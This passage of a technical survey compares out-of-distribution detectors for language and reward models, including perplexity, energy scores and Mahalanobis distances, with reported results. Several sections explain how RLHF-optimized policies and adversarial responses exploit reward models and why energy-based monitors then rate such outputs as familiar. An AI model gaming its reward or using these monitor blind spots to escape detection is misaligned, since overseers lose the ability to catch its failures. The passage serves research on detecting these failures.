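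*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) provides better evidence that perplexity reflects what was in the training data. It used OLMo, a language model whose pretraining corpus is public, and found that the perplexity of a statement correlated strongly with how often its short word sequences occurred in the corpus. For models whose training data are not public, including Llama 3.1 8B, the paper therefore uses perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity. Familiarity with word sequences is fairly superficial, though. A common idea in unusual wording would count as unfamiliar, and a false statement in common wording would count as familiar.

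The same study tested how well simple classifiers could tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activations. The classifiers performed worse as rewording and other changes took the statements further from the training data, as measured by perplexity, so an input's perplexity may be a useful warning sign. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed one model through training. On familiar data, checkpoints with lower perplexity also performed better, with a correlation of −0.94, but on OOD data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities. A model that becomes more confident can get more answers right and still have much higher perplexity, because a few confident mistakes can raise it sharply. Although this result compares checkpoints rather than inputs, it is a reason not to treat perplexity on unfamiliar data as a measure of quality.

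### Scoring the model's own text

Perplexity behaves differently on text from a language model than on the human text discussed so far, because the model builds a response out of tokens to which it gives fairly high probability. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI-generated text, reports that GPT-2 and similar models give such text systematically lower perplexity than human writing. It therefore reverses the score and treats low perplexity as the sign of a machine. An OOD detector with human writing as its reference runs into the house-number problem again, because generated text comes from a different source but looks more familiar than the reference data.

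*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies perplexity to whole conversations. The comparison also matters there, because prompts and responses may have different normal levels of perplexity. The same difficulty arises with summaries and translations, which Ren and colleagues scored using perplexity among other measures.

A language model can assign very high probability to very bad text. When Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematics problems, who had offered Isaac his daughter, the response repeated over and over that his daughter was not his mother. Repeated text is easy for a language model to predict. Suppose a 15-token sentence has a negative log-likelihood of 45 nats the first time and 1.5 nats each time after that (again, invented figures). Ten copies total 58.5 nats over 150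 tokens, a perplexity of about 1.5. A sensible answer of the same length might average 1.5 nats per token, a perplexity of about 4.5.

Likelihood can even favor an empty response. Suppose a model ends its response immediately once in 1,000 times, so the empty response has a probability of 0.001. A particular good response of 100 tokens, with an average probability of one half per token, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The model nearly always writes a good response because there are so many possible ones, but each one is less likely than the empty response. A detector that ranks responses by likelihood will therefore rank the empty one as the most familiar.

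Perplexity doesn't reliably correct this. It would flag an empty response, which contains only the end marker and would have a perplexity of 1,000 here. But because perplexity averages over tokens, a repetitive response gets a lower perplexity the longer it continues. A likelihood ratio also offers limited protection, because both models predict a repeated sentence easily and their likelihoods mostly cancel.

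Zhang and colleagues did find some use for the model's responses. To detect questions outside a fine-tuned model's field, they computed the ratio on the question, on the answer alone, and on the answer given the question. With school mathematics problems as the reference and MetaMath as the fine-tuned model, the ratio on the question had an AUROC of 0.11 for questions about encyclopedia passages, 0.05 for yes-or-no questions and 0.98 for questions about everyday physical tasks. They attribute the poor results to the questions being short. But a score with too little information should have an AUROC near 0.5, so short questions don't explain why the ranking was almost completely reversed for the first two sets.

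Scoring the answer given the question raised the three figures to 0.69, 0.72 and 0.99. But with a model fine-tuned on law, the same version of the score gave 0.39, 0.13 and 0.005, while the ratio on the answer alone gave 0.91, 0.89 and 0.99. Zhang and colleagues recommend the answer alone as the most consistent choice, although for the mathematics model it was close to guessing on the first two sets of questions, at 0.55 and 0.50. An operator would need examples of OOD questions to find out which version works for a given model, but the detector is meant to catch questions that nobody has collected.

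## Energy scores when the output is one number

Unlike likelihood, the energy score does not require a separate language model. It needs only logits, and a reward model already outputs one, the reward. With a single logit $r(x,y)$, the sum in the energy formula has one term:

$$E(x,y) = -\log e^{r(x,y)} = -r(x,y)$$

With a single output, the logarithm undoes the exponential, so the energy is the reward with its sign changed. A rule that flags high energy therefore flags low-reward responses and uses no information beyond the reward. On the cookery site, a very common kind of faulty pancake recipe with a reward of −2 would count as less familiar than a page of apologies with a reward of 6. Maximum softmax probability is even less useful, because the softmax of a single logit is always 1.

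### One logit for good responses, none for bad ones

A classifier has a logit for every class, so a familiar photograph of any class can produce a large sum and therefore a low energy. A reward model has only one output, which acts like the logit for a single class, "good response". Its training data pair each chosen response with a rejected one, and the loss trains the model to give the rejected response a lower reward. In any pair that the model ranks correctly, the rejected response has the higher energy, even though both responses are in the training set.

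A single number can still measure familiarity if it is trained to. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) adds a linear layer with one output to a text classifier, much like the scalar head of a reward model. Unlike the preference loss, its training objective compares real text with samples from a noise distribution, which teaches the model to assign low energy to real text.

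### Energy for a pair of responses

LeVine and colleagues treat the two responses in a comparison as if they were two classes. For a prompt with responses $y_0$ and $y_1$, whose rewards are $r_0$ and $r_1$, their score is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right)$$

Rewards of 2 and 1 give an energy of −2.31, and rewards of −3 and −4 give 2.69. Both pairs imply the same preference probability, 0.73, yet the detector's scores for them differ by 5.

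The score depends mostly on the better response. If $r_{\max}$ is the higher reward and $d$ is the gap between the two,

$$S = -r_{\max} - \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right)$$

The last term is never larger than log 2, or 0.69, so the energy lies within 0.69 of minus the higher reward. Suppose the second response in the pair with rewards 2 and 1 is replaced with gibberish that gets a reward of −10. The energy rises only from −2.31 to −2.00. A pair with one normal response and one very strange, low-scoring one can therefore look almost as familiar as a pair of normal responses.

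### Translated summaries and scrambled words

LeVine and colleagues tested this score in 2023 on a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The model was built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model that encodes text rather than generating it. Each test example was a post with two summaries and a record of which one people preferred. To create a distribution shift, they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. The table shows averages across the three languages.

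| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error | Energy AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | | |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.631 | 71.5% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.728 | 71.5% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.771 | 60.2% |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher reward. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are sorted into ten groups by confidence.

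The energy score did better than chance on all three shifts, and better on response shift, which also lowered accuracy more. But these results are weak for such an obvious change, since a simple language-identification program would separate French from English almost perfectly. The FPR95 was 60% to 72%, which means that a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of one class misclassifies well over half of the other.

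It is also unclear how much of the result reflects unfamiliarity. Since energy is roughly minus the higher reward, an AUROC of 0.728 mostly means that the higher-scoring of two translated summaries tended to get a lower reward than the higher-scoring of two English ones. A French summary of an English post is a worse answer for most readers, so its low reward may be justified. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was highest when the post and the summaries were in the same foreign language. Translation errors could have lowered the rewards in that case.

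In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, varying the chance of editing each word and repeating the experiment with ten sets of random edits. Energy detected the edited text more easily as edits became more frequent, and it beat maximum softmax probability. The translations behaved like text with about 15% of its words edited. LeVine and colleagues suggest that the model had learned links between languages during pretraining, so that its internal representation of a French summary was fairly close to that of an English one.

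When the responses had only a few edits, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. As the edits increased, its confidence fell too, until it was better calibrated than on the original text. Good calibration on scrambled summaries only means that the model was suitably unsure about text it could no longer rank well. The overconfidence on lightly edited text is the greater practical concern, because a small shift is harder to notice.

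Edits to the prompt had much less effect. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected, which suggests that the model's scores for summaries depended little on the post. Such scores can't help much in detecting unfamiliar prompts, which is consistent with the low AUROC of 0.631 for translated posts.

LeVine and colleagues do not present the random edits as typical of any real shift, and they point out that the original preference may no longer hold for heavily edited summaries. They used one reward model and one dataset, and left shifts in style and topic to later work. They did not test whether high energy identifies the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, which a user who wants a warning of errors needs to know.

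They chose energy partly because it needs only a reward model's output, which may be all that a user can see.

### When a policy raises the reward

Translation and random edits tend to lower rewards, while RLHF trains a policy to raise them. A detector that uses the negative reward as its score should therefore rank translated or edited text as more out-of-distribution than the original text, but rank the trained policy's outputs as less so.

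The reversal follows from exponential tilting for the best policy under the RLHF objective, because tilting can only move probability towards higher rewards. If the starting model's responses are the reference, using minus the reward as the score to detect the new policy's responses can never give an AUROC above 0.5, whatever the reward model has learned.

A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The best policy's rewards then follow the same bell curve moved up by $1/\beta$, and the energy score has

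$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The AUROC is 0.24 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.08 with $\beta = 0.5$. The harder the policy optimizes the reward, the more familiar its responses appear.

Real training only approximates this policy, so the prediction needs evidence. The two-room world of McKinney and colleagues is a small example, since places with spuriously high rewards would have had energy scores that indicate high familiarity.

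Large reward models make similar mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. They attacked three reward models that ranked among the best on a public benchmark. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the test pairs for the three models. For the model where people confirmed 83%, a language model acting as judge confirmed only 24%, possibly because the responses fooled it too.

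The search kept only responses that scored above the starting model's average for the same prompt, so an energy detector would have rated them all as more familiar than average. This shows that optimization can find such responses, but not how common they are. Unusual wording alone seldom produced a successful attack. When Bukharin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms and kept the best of 100 attempts, human judges confirmed only 13% to 20% of the attacks.

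In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked how unfamiliar responses became during training. They added a second output to the reward model that learned which tokens could plausibly come next in the preference data, and they called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this output ruled out. As training with standard methods went on, the reward rose and the ruled-out tokens became much more common. Average energy therefore fell while the responses moved away from the data.

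The reward model also became less reliable on these responses. Dai and colleagues used it to compare the policy's responses with the starting model's, and checked its preferences against those of a larger reward model, which stood in for human judges. The two agreed 75.9% of the time for supported responses but only 58.1% for unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward model scoring unfamiliar text too highly. They report averages over training and do not give an AUROC for energy on individual responses.

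Such an AUROC can be calculated from the results in *ReMoDetect*. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) wanted to tell text written by language models from text written by people, and found that reward models tend to score the former higher. Without further training, an OpenAssistant reward model detected GPT-4's stories with an AUROC of 0.928, and averaged 0.790 over stories, news and biomedical text. An energy detector with human writing as its reference reverses the score, so its AUROC would be 0.072 on the stories and 0.210 on average. LeVine and colleagues appear to have used the same kind of reward model, which means that much the same detector gets 0.77 on translated summaries and 0.07 on GPT-4's stories.

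Three other reward models, built on Gemma and Llama 3, also tended to give model-written stories higher rewards than human-written ones. For the OpenAssistant model, the gap between rewards for model-written and human-written text was narrower on biomedical text than on essays and stories.

This result shows only that energy fails when the reference distribution is human writing. Preference data usually include many responses written by language models, so GPT-4's stories may be at least as familiar to a reward model as human stories are. A failure with the reward model's own training data as the reference would be stronger evidence against energy.

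A direct test would save a policy's responses at regular points during RLHF and measure how well one reward model's energy score separates them from held-out responses in that model's preference data. We have found no such test, so the reversal is still a prediction, with good theoretical support and indirect evidence.

One possible fix is to flag rewards that are unusually high as well as unusually low, as two-sided likelihood tests do for images. In the normal example, flagging distance from the average reward would raise the AUROC from 0.24 to 0.64 with $\beta = 1$, and from 0.08 to 0.86 with $\beta = 0.5$. This requires many responses to the same prompt, because the average reward can differ arbitrarily between prompts. The rule would also be as likely to flag an excellent response as one that exploits the reward model.

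Other detectors use the reward model's internal representations instead of its score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a second model to recognise exploits from these representations. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) finds that the representations of hacked responses stand out from those of the starting model's responses.

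### The implicit reward in direct preference optimization

A policy trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it still implies a reward. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum in the denominator of that formula. Lin and colleagues leave out the last term, which depends only on the prompt, and use the first as the implicit reward. The one-logit energy is then

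$$E(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

For a DPO model, the energy score is $\beta$ times the log likelihood ratio between the base model and its fine-tuned version, computed on the response given the prompt. The energy detector and the likelihood-ratio detector are therefore the same.

DPO can raise the energy of the responses it trains on. Ordinary fine-tuning makes its training text more probable, but DPO only needs the chosen response's probability to rise relative to the rejected one's, so both can fall. Suppose the starting model gives two responses a log-probability of −100 each, and DPO lowers the chosen one to −104 and the rejected one to −112. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.4 and −1.2, so the energies are 0.4 and 1.2. The model now prefers the chosen response with a probability of 0.69, as it should, but a response whose probability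 training left unchanged has an energy of 0 and so counts as more familiar than either.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* reports that DPO and similar methods can make preferred responses less probable and reduce the total probability of all responses in the preference data. The lost probability must go to responses outside the data, which then have lower energy. A small number of tokens account for much of the change, so a few words may largely determine a response's energy.

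### Choosing which examples to relabel

An energy score can also help identify examples that need more careful judgement. In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) use an energy-based score to find examples that the reward model may have misjudged. They get feedback on those examples from an oracle, a judge whose answers they treat as correct, and use that feedback to update both the policy and the reward model. Two workshop versions of the paper report better scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models. They also report that the policy improved, one using MT-Bench and the other the LM Eval Harness.

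This use is less demanding than detection because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary label. Missed examples could matter more. If the score were simply minus the reward, the method would send low-scoring responses to the oracle and miss overrated ones, which are the ones a policy learns to exploit. To show that energy is responsible for the gains, an experiment would have to compare energy-based selection with relabelling the same number of randomly chosen examples.

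### Energy-based reward models

Some reward models are called "energy-based" but do not produce an energy score that measures how familiar an input is. An energy-based model is any model that defines probabilities through the exponential of a learned score, and those probabilities can be over many things besides inputs.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, use one to correct the rewards of an existing reward model. A small added network takes the features $e$ of a prompt and response, together with a possible reward $r$, and outputs a number $f(e,r)$ that is high when the two fit together. This defines a distribution over rewards:

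$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{e^{f(e,r)}}{Z(e)}$$

where $Z(e)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The network therefore estimates which rewards are plausible for a given response. Whether the response itself is familiar is a separate question, and the training cannot answer it. Adding any function of $e$ alone to $f$ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss stays the same too, so the freedom to shift rewards in the Bradley-Terry model returns in a new form.

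To train the network, Lochab and Zhang use the original model's rewards as approximate labels and discard the roughly 25% of pairs that model ranks wrongly. The network learns to score rewards close to the label higher than others drawn at random around it. At test time, the method starts from the original reward and adjusts it in small steps to maximize $f(e,r)$. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 42.7 to 46.0, compared with 41.9 for averaging several reward models.

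One step in the method resembles a two-sided detector. If the original reward falls outside the range from −2 to 2, the method discards it and starts from a random value within that range. Lochab and Zhang chose the limits based on the rewards their model usually gave. The step discards deserved high rewards along with exploited ones, and a reward model with a different usual range would need different limits.

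Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use "energy" in yet another sense in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*. They argue that the DPO loss can have several minima, only one of which makes the implicit reward match the true reward up to a constant. They attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model and replace it in training with an energy-based model. This changes how preferences are learned, but learning them better would not by itself make the reward measure how familiar an input is.

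### Energy over next-token logits

Language models avoid the one-logit problem, because they compute a logit for every token in the vocabulary at each step. If $z_t(v)$ is the logit for token $v$ at step $t$, the energy of that step is

$$E_t = -\log \sum_{v} e^{z_t(v)}$$

and the average over a response gives one score. An early use was to divide work between models. *E-LANG* (2022) uses energy to decide whether a small, fast language model can handle an input or a larger one should take over. *GOLD* (2024) averages energy over the output tokens to find examples that are unfamiliar to a small model, so that a larger model can generate more training data like them. It leaves out the examples with the most extreme energies because they are likely to be noise, so even here high energy does not always indicate a useful kind of unfamiliarity.

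As in an image classifier, the usual training loss does not determine the overall level of these logits, so token energy may tend to track familiarity in practice, but the loss does not guarantee it.

Recent work mostly uses token energy to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with semantic entropy. Semantic entropy samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups. If every answer has the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, even when all the answers are wrong. In some datasets, they are wrong in nearly half of these cases.

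Their score also groups answers by meaning, but it averages minus the logit of each token that the model actually chose. This differs from the energy formula, which sums over the whole vocabulary. Since $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = z_t(y_t) + E_t$, the score for a single response $y$ of $T$ tokens splits into two parts:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t(y_t) = \log \mathrm{PPL}(y) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t$$

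This score is the log of the perplexity plus the average energy. Ma and colleagues tested it with two language models on two sets of factual questions, CSQA (Chinese) and TriviaQA (English). The AUROCs below are for telling wrong answers from right ones.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy when all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
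| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

Semantic energy did better than semantic entropy in all four settings, by 3 to 6 points. When all the samples agreed, semantic entropy gave every question the same value and so scored exactly 0.5, while semantic energy still provided some information. Semantic energy was still a weak predictor of error, with an FPR95 between 64% and 75% over all questions.

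*HalluField* (2025) reports a similar tendency with different energy-like measures. For three smaller language models and two question sets, the measures were higher on average for hallucinated answers than for correct ones. How well the measures separated the two kinds of answer depended on the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, so the method combines results from several temperatures.

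These experiments test for wrong answers, so they don't show whether token energy can identify unfamiliar questions. They also don't show how much the energy term adds, because Ma and colleagues compared their score only with semantic entropy and not with perplexity alone. Perplexity is part of the score, and it too can differ between questions on which all the samples agree.

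## Feature distance for generated text

Feature distances use a model's internal activations instead of its probabilities or logits. A summary or a letter has no class label, so the simplest Mahalanobis distance for text treats the whole reference set as one group with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores a text $x$ by

$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = (h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu)$$

where $h(x)$ is one vector that stands for the whole text. Language models don't produce such a vector directly. They compute a vector for each token at each layer, so a 500-token article passing through 32 layers leaves 16,000 of them. Whoever builds the detector has to pick a layer, combine the tokens somehow, choose between the input and the output, and decide whether one Gaussian is enough.

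### Which layer

The distance responds to different kinds of anomaly at different layers. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fitted a Gaussian to the token vectors at each layer of three small language models and scored each sentence by summing its tokens' scores. In the lower layers, the score mostly reflected how rare the words were. For RoBERTa, the best of the three models, grammatical errors such as "the boy eat the sandwich" raised the score from the third or fourth of 12 layers onwards. Mismatches of meaning, such as "the house eats the sandwich", generally raised it only from about the ninth layer. Merely implausible sentences, such as "the customer served the waitress", had almost no effect at any layer.

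A detector that uses an early layer may therefore flag little besides unusual vocabulary, and none of RoBERTa's layers would have helped much to detect fluent text that describes something unlikely. The other two models responded only to the grammatical errors. All three did much worse at the last layer, probably because it specialises in predicting words, yet feature distances commonly use that layer.

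### One Gaussian or several

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, argue that a single Gaussian is a poor fit for the features of text generation models because it describes only one cluster. When they plotted the features of translation models in two dimensions, the sentences formed several clusters. With a classifier, one can fit a mean to each class, but the sentences that a translation model receives have no predefined classes.

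Fitting a single Gaussian to clustered reference data can make unfamiliar text look familiar. Suppose the features have one dimension and the reference data form two equal clusters centred on −3 and 3, each with variance 1. The Gaussian fitted to both clusters has mean 0 and variance 10 (1 within the clusters plus 9 between them). A typical familiar text at 3 scores 9/10 = 0.9, while a text at 0, where there are almost no reference data, scores 0, the lowest possible. If OOD texts are centred on 0 with variance 1, the AUROC is 0.03. Using the distance to the nearer cluster instead raises the AUROC to 0.93.

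The single Gaussian did much better than this in Darrin and colleagues' own experiments. Its AUROC was 0.92 when translation models received the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, 0.78 when they received text from another field, such as medicine, and 0.84 when a chatbot received unexpected kinds of conversation. The best of the detectors they proposed, which use next-token probabilities instead of features, reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.86 on the same three tests.

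Adding more Gaussians hasn't helped much either. Li and colleagues tested mixtures on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. One Gaussian identified the unacceptable sentence in 83.0% of pairs, eight in 84.9%, and 16 in only 82.7%. Their 1,000 training sentences contain about 15,000 tokens, so each of 16 Gaussians has on average fewer than 1,000 tokens to estimate a 768-dimensional covariance. Clusters in the data also harm a single Gaussian mainly when OOD texts fall between them, and with hundreds of dimensions, a strange text can differ in many other directions.

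Another remedy is to keep one Gaussian but fit it more carefully. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes robust density estimation, which first compresses the features with a non-linear method and then estimates their covariance in a way that is less sensitive to outliers. The compression is meant for features whose distribution isn't roughly elliptical.

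### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues changed what the distance is compared with. They worked with encoder-decoder models, in which one network (the encoder) reads the input and another (the decoder) writes the output. For the summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles, the method goes as follows:

1. Run the encoder on 10,000 BBC articles and average its final-layer vectors over the tokens of each article. The result is the input embedding $z$.
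2. Run the decoder on the human-written summaries of those articles and average in the same way, which gives the output embedding $w$.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the input embeddings and another to the output embeddings.
4. Fit two background Gaussians in the same way to 10,000 documents from C4, a broad collection of web pages. These documents have no human summaries, so the model writes them.
5. For a new article, compute the distance to the BBC Gaussian and subtract the distance to the background Gaussian.

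The result is the relative Mahalanobis distance. For the input,

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma) - \mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ belong to the background. Subtraction removes oddities that have nothing to do with the BBC. If an article lies 4 units from both means in a direction where both Gaussians have variance 1, that direction adds 16 to each distance and nothing to the difference.

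The relative distance is a likelihood ratio in another form. The negative log density of a Gaussian is half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \log\frac{p_0(z)}{p(z)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

where $p$ and $p_0$ are the densities under the two Gaussians. The last term is the same for every text, so the relative distance ranks texts exactly as the ratio does. Dividing a base model's likelihood by its fine-tuned version's uses the same idea, except that those are probabilities of the text itself, and their logarithms add up over tokens. Averaging the vectors first avoids that direct dependence on length.

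Ren and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a logistic regression (a basic two-class classifier) to tell BBC embeddings from web embeddings and using its output for "web" as the OOD score. If the two Gaussians had the same covariance, the squared terms in the relative distance would cancel and leave a linear function of $z$, the same form that logistic regression uses. With different covariances, the relative distance can give a curved boundary between familiar and unfamiliar embeddings.

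### Summaries of other newspapers

These are the AUROCs from 2022 for the BBC summariser:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publications | Reddit stories | Chat transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Input, binary classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
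| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Output, binary classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Every feature method detected the chat transcripts and Reddit stories almost perfectly. The methods differed more on near-OOD data. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity was worse than guessing, plain distance on the input was mediocre, and subtracting the background helped a great deal. An energy score averaged over the summary's tokens did slightly better than perplexity on these articles, at 0.460, but was still worse than guessing, although it reached 0.981 on the chat transcripts.

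A nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that the features form a single cluster. On the input features, it beat the plain Mahalanobis distance for CNN and Daily Mail (0.887 against 0.651) but did worse on each of the other four OOD datasets in the study, so assuming a single cluster can't be the main weakness of the plain distance here. Ren and colleagues took the number of neighbours, 1,000, from earlier work on images and did not tune it.

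The larger advantage may come from the background data. Perplexity and the plain distance use only BBC articles, while the relative distance and the classifier also use thousands of web pages. A crawl as broad as C4 probably contains plenty of journalism from other publishers, so the classifier can learn what separates the BBC from everything else, and it then groups a CNN article with everything else. Using this data is legitimate because web text is easy to collect in advance, but it makes the comparison with perplexity uneven. The study did not include a likelihood ratio with the same background data, which would have been a fairer comparison.

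The classifier was best at separating CNN articles from BBC ones, but its scores for other newspapers largely overlapped with those for chats. The relative distance placed other newspapers between BBC articles and chats. An operator who wants to accept small departures and reject large ones would probably prefer the relative distance.

For the plain distance, using output features instead of input features raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.944. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, which may be repetitive or irrelevant, look very different from the human-written ones used to fit the output Gaussian. If so, the output distance partly detects the summariser's failures. For example, "All images are copyrighted" is an unusual summary for a BBC article, even if the CNN article that prompted it is ordinary.

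The method can also locate the strange part of an article. Ren and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and recomputed the score. In a news article with tweets pasted into it, removing the tweets lowered the score, while removing sentences of the main text raised it.

### Weaker results on translation

Results were weaker for a model that translates between English and French. Excluding the legal sentences, which every method scored as familiar, AUROCs ranged from 0.534 to 0.900 for the plain input distance and from 0.798 to 0.969 for the relative distance. On noisy Reddit comments, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.668 and the relative distance 0.943. Perplexity had AUROCs from 0.343 to 0.657 and ranked medical text, computing text and film subtitles as more familiar than the held-out sentences. The translation datasets consist of single sentences, which differ less between sources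 than whole documents do.

Ren and colleagues conclude that output features work better for summaries and input features for translation. In their results, this holds by small margins for the relative distance and the classifier. But the plain distance worked better with output features for translation too, on eight of the nine datasets, so the better choice of features depends on the score as well as the task.

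### Decoder-only models

Most current language models use a single network, with no separate encoder, to process the prompt and generate the continuation. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the vector for the prompt's last token can reflect the whole prompt. This makes it a natural choice for $h(x)$.

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested the Mahalanobis distance on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. With film reviews or newsgroup posts as the reference and other datasets as far OOD, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size without fine-tuning. For near OOD, they split requests to a bank by type, using one half as the reference and the other as OOD. The AUROC was 0.896 for the smallest model and 0.951 for the largest. A little fine-tuning on the reference requests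 raised the smallest model's AUROC to 0.958, which made up for the large difference in size.

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, did best. They attribute its success to LLaMA's evenly spread embeddings. The average cosine similarity between two sentences was about 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In RoBERTa it was 0.999, so nearly all sentence embeddings point the same way and their direction carries little information.

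The results only partly support the ranking. When the models had the full reference data and no fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC in ten of 16 comparisons and cosine distance in five, with one tie, and most of the gaps were tiny. Cosine distance was clearly better when examples were scarce. With one example per class, it still scored between 0.905 and 0.991, while the Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.5 because one point per class is not enough to estimate a covariance. This makes cosine distance useful to an operator with little data, but does not make it the best detector overall.

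The explanation fares better than the ranking. An average similarity of 0.5 is still some way from evenly spread, which would put it near zero, but it leaves room for directions to differ. On film reviews, cosine distance trailed the Mahalanobis distance by 0.05 with RoBERTa's features and by 0.001 with LLaMA's, as one would expect if crowding were the problem. (On newsgroup posts the two were level for both models.)

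All of the inputs came from classification tasks. The banking requests have labels, the fine-tuned model outputs only a class name, and the Mahalanobis distance appears to use a mean for each class. The experiments show that a decoder-only model's features contain enough information to separate kinds of input, but not how well a single Gaussian fitted without labels works on requests to an assistant. They also don't cover the features of long responses.

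### Distances for each token

A common method for generated responses follows the encoder-decoder work. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) suggests averaging the decoder's last hidden vectors over the generated tokens. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested such averages on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with eleven datasets of summaries and questions. They measured how well high distances pick out bad responses, on a scale where 0 means withholding responses at random and 1 means withholding them perfectly. In most cases, the plain, relative and robust distances all scored close to zero or below.

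Their alternative reverses the order of the two steps. It computes a distance for every token first and averages the distances afterwards. Algebra shows what this adds. Write $d(h)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance of a vector $h$ from the reference mean, and $\bar h$ for the average of a text's $T$ token vectors. With the same mean and covariance throughout,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d(h_t) = d(\bar h) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t-\bar h)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h_t-\bar h)$$

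Averaging the vectors first keeps only the first term on the right. It discards the second, which measures how widely the text's tokens scatter around their own average. Suppose the reference has mean 0 and variance 1, one text has tokens at −1 and 1, and another has tokens at −3 and 3. Both texts average to 0, so averaging first puts both at distance 0 from the reference, although their average token distances are 1 and 9. *AP-OOD* designs its detector to address the same failure, replacing the simple average with attention pooling, which gives tokens different weights.

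Token-level distances did better than averaged vectors on every dataset except one set of chat summaries, where all the methods performed similarly. The middle layers usually worked best.

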